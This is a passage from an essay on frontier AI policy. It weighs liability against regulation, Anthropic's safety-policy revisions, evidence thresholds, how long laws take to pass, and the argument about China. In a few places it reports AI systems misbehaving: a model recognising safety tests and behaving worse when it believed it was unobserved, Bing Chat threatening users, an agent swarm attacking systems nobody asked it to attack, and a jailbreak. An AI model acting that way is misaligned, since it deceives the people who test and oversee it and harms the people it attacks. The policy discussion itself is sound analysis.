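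The first half of the dilemma supports Amodei's caution about the laws proposed in 2023 and 2024, but the second half counts against it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, late control is hard because people have by then acquired a stake in the technology. Many people now have a stake in AI. Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors and executives have paid for election campaigns against legislators who sponsor AI laws.

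Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A legislature can repeal a safety rule that proves too strict, though repeal may take years and the rule may do a great deal of harm in the meantime. Extinction is irreversible, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Someone who expects a ten percent risk of extinction should therefore worry more about locking in the technology than the rule.

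### How early rules fared in other industries

Safety rules can stay in force after the technology they were written for has changed. In 1953 US regulators restricted twin-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, because piston engines often failed. Jet engines proved far more reliable, but twin-engine jets remained under the limit until 1985, when the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes. For years the rule made airlines fly longer routes or use bigger aircraft, which raised their costs more than it harmed safety.

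A financial rule did more damage. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies had rated highly. Other regulators also came to rely on ratings, which gave investors a reason to buy highly rated mortgage securities whether or not the ratings were sound. Many of those securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In 2010, 35 years after the Commission's rule, Congress told regulators to remove the ratings from their rules.

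The closest parallel to Amodei's complaint about effort spent on the wrong risks is nuclear power regulation. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident began with smaller failures, and the plant's operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission faulted the regulators for neglecting both minor failures and the role of plant operators.

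Yet the plant's other protections held well enough that *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected radiation deaths at zero. The article treats nuclear power and civil aviation as successes of early precaution, although experts could not calculate the risks well. It credits several layers of protection, a small number of facilities with competent operators, and wide agreement that the dangers needed control. Frontier AI also comes from a few capable companies, but its protections are less mature and people disagree about the danger. The article lists technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and AI fits that description.

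Amodei gives drug approval as an example of outdated regulation. He says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. AI may make that assumption wrong. He proposes that agencies set standards for accepting computer simulations in place of some experiments, while continuing to test drugs. Slow testing is a poor reason to stop requiring evidence that a drug works, and it is also a poor reason to drop safety requirements for AI.

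### Laws that are easier to correct

Legislators can reduce lock-in without leaving everything to companies. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to show that it still works. But a useful law can lapse through inaction, as US security rules for high-risk chemical plants did in July 2023 when Congress did not renew them. Since most people who fear AI expect the danger to grow, a duty to review the law every year or two would be safer than automatic expiry.

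Legislators can also set the goal in a statute and let an agency or standards body write the details, which can then change without a new statute. Delegation works badly when the delegate has a stake in the outcome. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people. A law that relied on private AI auditors would have to specify who chooses and pays them.

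An outcome-based duty requires a company to achieve a result but lets it choose the method. In 2016 the FAA replaced many detailed design requirements for small aircraft with performance standards of this kind. The duty of reasonable care in the amended SB 1047 would similarly have left developers to write their own plans, and courts could have expected more of them as knowledge improved. The lock-in argument is therefore much weaker against the amended bill than against a law that prescribes particular tests.

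Anthropic has revised its own policy in the same direction. Version 3.4 recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, but it does not prescribe a fixed list of controls. It adds that the best way to apply this across the industry is probably to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate. If those third parties had legal powers, this would be enforcement before harm occurs, and legislators would not need to know in advance which safeguards work.

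California's experience so far also suggests that a state can still reconsider its policy after passing an early law. About a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the state unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These are only proposals, however, and adding requirements is different from removing bad ones.

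### Why liability after a catastrophe is not enough

The deterrence model also needs testing against the economics of accident law. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which favors liability, as Anthropic argued. For the worst AI disasters, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit both favor regulation.

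Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's full award "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats an accident that would create a $100,000 liability exactly like one that would create a $30,000 liability. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety. Liability then fails to stop the company from engaging in too much dangerous activity and taking too little care.

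AI companies are much richer than Shavell's utility, but they could also cause much more harm. The table uses the earlier figure of $14.2 million per death and is based on the generous assumption that a company could pay out its entire $1.5 trillion market value.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Share the company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack at SB 1047's minimum | $500 million | All |
| 100,000 deaths | $1.4 trillion | All, barely |
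| 1.3 million deaths (US toll of Covid-19) | $18 trillion | 8% |
| 340 million deaths (all Americans) | $4,800 trillion | 0.03% |

A precaution that cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a Covid-sized disaster by half a percentage point would be worth $92 billion to the public. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the precaution would lower the company's expected payments by only $7.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

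Anthropic's proposal resembles a negligence rule, which Shavell finds less vulnerable to this problem. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If the disaster has a ten percent chance of happening and proper care requires only the $10 billion precaution, buying it saves the company an expected $150 billion in liability. But a court has to know what proper care is. Anthropic objected to regulators because nobody knew this yet, and judges have no better access to unfinished research. They would have hindsight, but only after the disaster. If every company's practices were weak, a plan that matched them might also pass as best practice.

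After an extinction there would be no plaintiffs, courts or shareholders. An AI-backed dictatorship might keep courts, but there would be no chance of a fair trial. Executives want to survive whether or not a liability law exists. Liability therefore adds almost no deterrent against the outcomes that make a ten percent estimate so alarming.

Insurance helps only partly. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance strengthens a company's incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful it is, and weakens them when insurers cannot. Compulsory insurance may also shut out small companies that would have done valuable work. An insurer would need to assess the same uncertain safety practices as a regulator, and no private insurer could pay for millions of deaths.

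Liability can still deter smaller disasters, and it covers dangers that regulators overlook. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that when regulators know too little and liability deters too weakly, combining regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. This supports a binding minimum safety standard with liability on top, which is closer to the amended SB 1047 than to Anthropic's first proposal.

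### What companies did with their freedom to revise

The deterrence model depends on companies improving their plans as they learn. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented test of whether they do, and some of its changes have strengthened it while others have weakened it.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Fewer tests, with more time for each |
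| October 2024 | General security goals in place of specific safeguards | More freedom over methods |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | End of the promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards; new Risk Reports | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Company's oversight trust may request outside review of Risk Reports | Stricter |

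In October 2024, Anthropic replaced clumsy requirements with better ones, as defenders of flexibility would hope. The insider exemption is harder to judge. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend mainly on theft. But it made this change just as the requirement began to matter, in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model.

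The February 2026 change was larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The third dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the costliest measures, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

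One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Finally, it argued that a careful company that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe.

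Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and note that Anthropic kept its existing protections. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause. They prefer an honest weaker promise to one that nobody expects Anthropic to keep. But they point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic's logic supports stronger regulation. A company can fix a badly designed test by itself, but it can't safely accept an expensive safeguard unless its competitors are bound too.

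Nonbinding goals can produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one such goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Meeting this goal was useful to Anthropic and did not require it to delay a product, so it is little evidence of how the company would treat a goal that required a delay.

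Other companies have faced the same pressure. OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the threshold for critical cyber capability, and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies with this flexibility can tighten their rules quickly when they see a danger, but they are not obliged to.

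### The argument at ten percent

Someone who expects a ten percent risk can, without contradiction, oppose a law that prescribes particular tests or safeguards while the research is unsettled. That was a fair objection to parts of the original SB 1047. Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably after legislators changed those parts, which is consistent with that objection.

Anyone who opposes every binding rule must also believe that legislators cannot write a workable duty of care, require outside review of safety plans or correct their mistakes in time. The history of aviation and nuclear regulation makes that hard to believe, although it also shows that corrections can take decades. Someone who estimates a ten percent chance of catastrophe can consistently rely on the deterrence model alone only if most of that risk comes from disasters that a company could pay for and a court would survive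 to judge. Amodei's estimate includes catastrophes on the scale of human civilisation, so he needs binding safeguards that take effect before harm occurs.

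## Should binding rules wait for evidence of danger?

People who want binding safeguards in place before a catastrophe can still disagree about how early to impose them. Until mid-2026, Anthropic's position was that governments should first require disclosure and add restrictions once the risks were clearer, so that legislators would be less likely to lock in the wrong practices. This plan works only if evidence of the danger appears early enough for legislators to pass a law in time.

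### The case for disclosure first

Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action should depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write a rule that would address it. He saw a decent chance that such action would eventually be necessary.

A company can choose to guard against a risk it finds credible, but a law also binds companies that doubt the risk, and Amodei accepted that they might be right. He also feared that a rule that wasted time without making anyone safer would cause a backlash against safety laws in general. Transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would meanwhile help people learn how likely and how severe the dangers were. He added that people looking for evidence had to be honest enough to find a lack of danger, if that was the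 truth.

Amodei was more willing to act on biological weapons, and thought the time for a law aimed at this danger might be approaching soon. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company had added filters to block help with these weapons. The filters made up close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models, and nothing stopped a competitor from leaving them out to save money.

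In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which he linked to the discovery that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity" and could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He proposed mandatory third-party tests of the most capable models in four areas:

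- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers

Under the Anthropic CEO's proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, in a system based on the FAA. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

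Amodei's change of position counts against the suspicion that executives who ask for evidence will never accept any. But Mythos Preview was evidence about cyberattacks, which he had given little space in January because they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and may be easier to defend against. In June he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. He was therefore asking for binding rules on some dangers before the evidence for them was complete, as Wiener had done with SB 1047 two years earlier.

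Amodei also gave a political reason for starting with transparency, saying it had "felt like all that was possible". State legislation partly supports him. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This reason does not depend on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. It justifies accepting a weak rule when a strong one cannot pass, but California's legislature did pass SB 1047, and only the governor stopped it.

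### Saying in advance what evidence would be enough

People who want rules to wait for evidence often don't say what evidence would be enough. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote him as an example of a wider trend. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". Amodei's own phrase in January was "clearer thresholds of risk". A legislator could not tell from any of these descriptions which test result would justify a rule.

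In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has a certain capability, it will put certain safeguards in place and delay release or further development until it has done so. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The triggering capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

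The developer may therefore release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it.

The ideal test would give novices the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can have people practise similar laboratory steps with a harmless organism, or ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes might or might not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the safeguards compulsory when tests show that the capability is near. Testers also have to try hard to bring out a model's abilities, because better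 prompting or extra tools may reveal some that a casual test missed.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability next year will expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests.

Anthropic's policy on biological weapons suggests how much time a fixed trigger can save. The policy set a threshold in advance, and in May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because tests showed it was getting close to that threshold. Amodei called for binding rules 13 months later. Other companies would also have had to add safeguards during those 13 months if a statute had contained the same trigger and their models had reached it.

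Without a fixed trigger for action, people can get used to each new warning sign. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The essay proposes that companies now act on the promises they would have made then. Nobody can establish what those promises would have been, which is a practical reason to write down future commitments.

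### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted studies of how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

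In the meantime, they recommended more transparency, an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse, and a "blueprint" matching particular capabilities or harms to policy responses. The blueprint would amount to a set of if-then commitments, though they left its contents to future meetings.

Others cited the need for evidence to argue for a longer delay than this. The newsletter Transformer observed in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. Their calls implied that laws should not address such risks until researchers knew more.

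Casper and colleagues replied that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share or even record it. Lawyers warn firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help a plaintiff in court. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

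They also compared the calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They pointed out that five of the seventeen researchers, including a Meta vice president, had ties to for-profit companies that the statement had not listed. The statement's website later added a general notice about unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

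Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had adopted only one by February 2025, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since adopted others.

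Critics object that process rules may lead to more burdensome ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information these rules produced persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

They make the stronger argument about where evidence comes from, but their case for process rules does not show that governments should already be blocking models. The two groups hold similar views on disclosure. SB 1047 combined process rules with a substantive ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Lack of evidence was a reasonable objection to the ban but a poor one to the rest of the bill, because the testing, audit and reporting duties would have produced evidence.

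### What waiting is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. A company that is unsure of demand may put off building a factory, because it could not easily recover the money and may know more in a year. Waiting to pass a safety rule can have value for the same reason. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, nobody will have paid for useless precautions. But a catastrophe closes off choices too, so waiting is worthwhile only if evidence of the danger arrives before irreversible harm does.

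The weak and very expensive rule in the earlier example costs $850 billion and removes 5 percent of a 10 percent risk of killing all Americans, a benefit worth $24 trillion. Suppose that waiting costs nothing in itself and would eventually reveal for certain whether the disaster was coming. There is a 90 percent chance that it is not, in which case waiting would save the country $850 billion. But if it is coming, legislators might find out too late to pass the rule. Under these assumptions, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of finding out too late, given that the disaster is coming, is below about 3 percent.

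Waiting is easier to justify for a smaller disaster. If the catastrophe would kill 1.3 million people and the rule costs $80 billion, waiting is better unless the chance of finding out too late is above about 85 percent. Someone who sees a ten percent chance of a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 can therefore reasonably wait, but someone who sees the same chance of extinction needs to be almost sure of a timely warning first.

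That confidence is hard to justify for AI that behaves well only while people are testing it. In his January essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of the company's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model internally to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse. He also wrote that some flaws from training might become evident only when it was too late. Waiting for clearer evidence of such a flaw could mean collecting reassuring test results until the system failed.

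Cyberattacks are easier to learn from than biological attacks, because weak cyberattacks usually come before strong ones and leave victims who can report them. A biological attack might come without such warning, since the first successful one could kill millions.

Disclosure rules help here because they bring in information sooner. Amodei described them in June as a way to "preserve optionality" and prepare to react quickly. Passing a moderate safety rule early can also keep options open, unless the rule is expensive or hard to change.

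### Can a law arrive in time?

Waiting for evidence of danger works only if the warning comes early enough for people to agree that it is real, pass a law and put it into effect before the catastrophe. Recent AI laws show roughly how long this takes.

| Law | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| California | Introduction of SB 1047 (February 2024) to signing of SB 53 (September 2025) | 19 months |
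| California | Introduction to signing of SB 53 alone | Almost 9 months |
| New York | Passage of the RAISE Act (June 2025) to its taking effect (January 2027) | 18 months |
| European Union | Proposal of the AI Act (April 2021) to its entry into force (August 2024) | 39 months |
| European Union | Proposal to first duties for general-purpose models (August 2025) | 51 months |

In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Writing afterward, in September 2026, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

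If that incident was the warning, the time available runs out between March and September 2027. A law that took 19 months would arrive in April 2028, at least seven months too late. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would enter into force in December 2029. Only a law passed as quickly as California's SB 53, which took nine months, could arrive in time, and legislators had already spent a year arguing over SB 53's predecessor. SB 53 also requires much less of developers than a system for testing and blocking models would.

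Amodei's estimate is about what a swarm might be able to do, not what one will do. A captured internet would fall far short of extinction, and worse disasters may be further off. Dating the warning to the appearance of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 would give legislators up to five more months, but the total would still be slightly less than 19 months.

The January essay has the same problem. In it, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be as little as one to two years away. If decisive evidence had appeared that month, a law that took 19 months would have arrived in August 2027, when such AI might already have existed for several months. Anthropic had recognised the problem in 2024, when *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "knee-jerk regulation". Those eighteen months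 ended at about the time Mythos Preview appeared. The main American laws on frontier AI then required little more than disclosure.

Governments can move faster in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The executive branch can act even faster. In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models. The order was formally voluntary but went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

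That month Anthropic also disabled two models for all its customers worldwide, saying that a government directive had effectively forced it to. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. The two sides began working on a common method for judging jailbreaks only after this dispute.

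So a government can stop a release quickly, but it may do so before anyone has agreed on the test. Emergency powers also cannot supply trained evaluators quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's June proposal. It found that most of what the plan needed, including threshold definitions and organisations to assess models, did not yet exist. Building these would add to the time needed to pass a law.

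### Passing the law before the danger arrives

Legislators can avoid much of the delay by passing a law whose strictest duties apply only once a model crosses a set threshold. SB 1047 partly took this approach, since no publicly known model had yet crossed its thresholds. But those thresholds were based on computing power and training cost, which are easy to measure but are weak indicators of what a model can do. Anthropic's 2026 proposal set the computing threshold ten times lower, which suggests how quickly such figures can become outdated.

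A law based on capabilities could require outside testing from the start and fund the evaluators. Safeguards such as protection against theft, or a ban on release, would become compulsory when a model came near the tripwire. The only delay after a warning would be the time needed to confirm the test result and apply the safeguards.

Defining the trigger is difficult but possible. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring. The deception must materially raise the risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Similar wording could define when dormant duties take effect. The bill's definition also covers harm from a catastrophe that has already happened, which would be useless as a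 trigger for prevention.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the same approach to countries, which would agree in advance on duties that take effect when AI reaches dangerous capabilities. The argument for signing early is that a breakthrough could shorten the warning to a few months of training. One objection, which appears alongside another version of the proposal, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, is that countries would race toward dangerous capabilities and hope they could stop. Leaving a buffer below the dangerous level reduces this risk if the tests are reliable, but doesn't help against a capability nobody thought to test for.

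Dormant duties would also have to be legally binding, because a company can withdraw a voluntary one. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back inadequately protected models. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run. He hoped that regulators could begin to use tested versions of them in about two years, but warned that very fast progress might bring dangerous capabilities before those versions were ready.

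### Waiting with a ten percent estimate

Someone can expect a ten percent risk of extinction and still want the strictest rules to wait for a defined trigger without contradicting themselves. The trigger should already be in law, leave room for error and depend on tests that the developer does not control. The person must also believe that the tests would reveal the danger in time. That is plausible when the danger is a model helping people make weapons, but much less so when a model hides its behaviour, so outside testing and protection against model theft should not wait.

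Waiting for evidence that nobody has defined is much harder to reconcile with that estimate. It also requires believing that a clear warning will come well over a year before the disaster, or that an emergency order will be enough. Executives who think AI will advance slowly can believe this. Amodei's timelines made it doubtful even in January 2026, although he supported disclosure rules in the meantime and called for stricter ones within five months.

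In his June proposal, Amodei writes that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures but should not get ahead of themselves. He does not say which test result would trigger those measures. If the change is as close as he suggests, legislators would have to start defining the trigger now.

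## Would safety rules let China take the lead?

An American law with well-chosen triggers would still do little to restrain developers in China. If it slowed American companies while Chinese ones kept going, China might build the most capable AI first, and the world might be in more danger than without the law. In the earlier inequality, this objection concerns e, the risk that a rule adds.

The argument depends on three claims:

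- Safety rules would slow American companies appreciably.
- China would not slow down too.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

Opposing safety rules because China might take the lead makes sense only if the rules would slow American companies considerably, China would not adopt similar rules, and AI would be more dangerous with China in the lead. A rule that delays American companies by a week would leave their lead almost intact, and if China matched the rule, the gap would not change. If AI would be equally dangerous whoever led, losing the lead would not add to the danger.

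### Who has made the argument

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its advice on the planned AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for the industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critique by a law professor at Peking University, quotes the submission at length. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws could burden companies, hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security, a concern it had also raised in its 2024 letter against SB 1047. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. In its submission, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

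Two months later a Senate committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, said the United States would beat China by innovating faster and should not burden developers with "European-style regulations". The Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to beat China. Altman, who testified, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That standard would allow some rules but no delay, however much the delay might improve safety. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which would almost certainly have slowed OpenAI down.

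The argument was already familiar in Congress by then. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared. Two were that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop it. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, told senators to balance security and misuse "against preserving the U.S. lead".

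Leach points out that the industry described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. Another witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting China's regulations because they would harm the public. His warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules would let China take the lead, since it implies that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. The study relies on selected quotations and does not count how often people made each argument, so it cannot show whether the China argument changed any senator's vote.

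Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead but supports binding rules in the United States. In July 2023 he told the Senate that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. He was objecting to a pause, and his calls for binding rules came later.

He wrote in his September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China and to do more against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also called for American companies to slow down and for governments to try to bring China under similar limits. The restrictions support the slowdown because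 a larger lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. OpenAI's 2025 submission used the same rivalry as a reason for fewer rules.

### How much of the lead a rule would use up

Whether a delay matters depends on how far ahead American companies are. In 2023 Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), for their article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The gap has since become much smaller, though estimates of it vary:

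- **User ratings:** In Stanford University's AI Index, which Abiri cites, the best American model's lead in one popular ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
- **Overall performance:** Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent.
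- **Time:** A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months.
- **Cyberattacks:** In a British and American test of hacking ability, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

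The percentages come from different comparisons and do not convert into months. The gap can be small on a general test but large in a dangerous skill, as the hacking scores suggest. A lead of four to nine months is a reasonable working figure.

A transparency rule would use up almost none of that lead. A testing rule that held back each new model for a month would use up a quarter of a four-month lead or a ninth of a nine-month one. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can train its next model while others test the current one. But a six-month pause on development could erase a four-month lead.

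Some safety rules would help protect the US lead. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard their models against theft, and a rival that steals a model catches up at once.

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. When Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, it authorised those companies 40 percent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that regulators can become faster, but because they compare one form of regulation with another, they do not show that a regulated company moves faster than an unregulated one. Even a 9.9-month review would use up all of a nine-month lead. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50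 billion a year to American banks' costs.

The Trump administration has itself accepted a short delay for security. In June 2026, it blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The government had to use export control laws because the country had no AI safety law.

#### Does a short lead matter?

Abiri also argues that a lead is not worth sacrificing safety for, because rivals catch up so quickly. AI becomes cheaper to build and run every year, researchers change jobs, and companies publish or leak their methods. The cost of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A country that skipped safeguards would gain a few months' advantage and take on risks that last much longer.

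But a short lead is also easier to lose. The dispute is about what a country could do with a lead of a few months. If AI takes over most AI research, the leader's progress might accelerate so much that nobody else could catch up. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, though he doubts that it would. Someone who expects such an acceleration has good reason to care who is ahead when it starts, and also to want strong safeguards by then, because people would have less time to notice and correct a failure.

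### What China requires of its own developers

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defended Trump's decision to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Sacks wrote that the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, which he said it would "obviously not." By then, China's binding rules on generative AI were more than a year old.

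Those rules, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Developers must file details of their algorithms with the government and pass a security assessment. Taipei Times (2024) describes the safety tests as stringent and says they partly check whether a model's answers agree with socialist values. According to Abiri, the Chinese company Baidu had to delay its Ernie Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. This system is closer to pre-release approval than anything California or New York has enacted.

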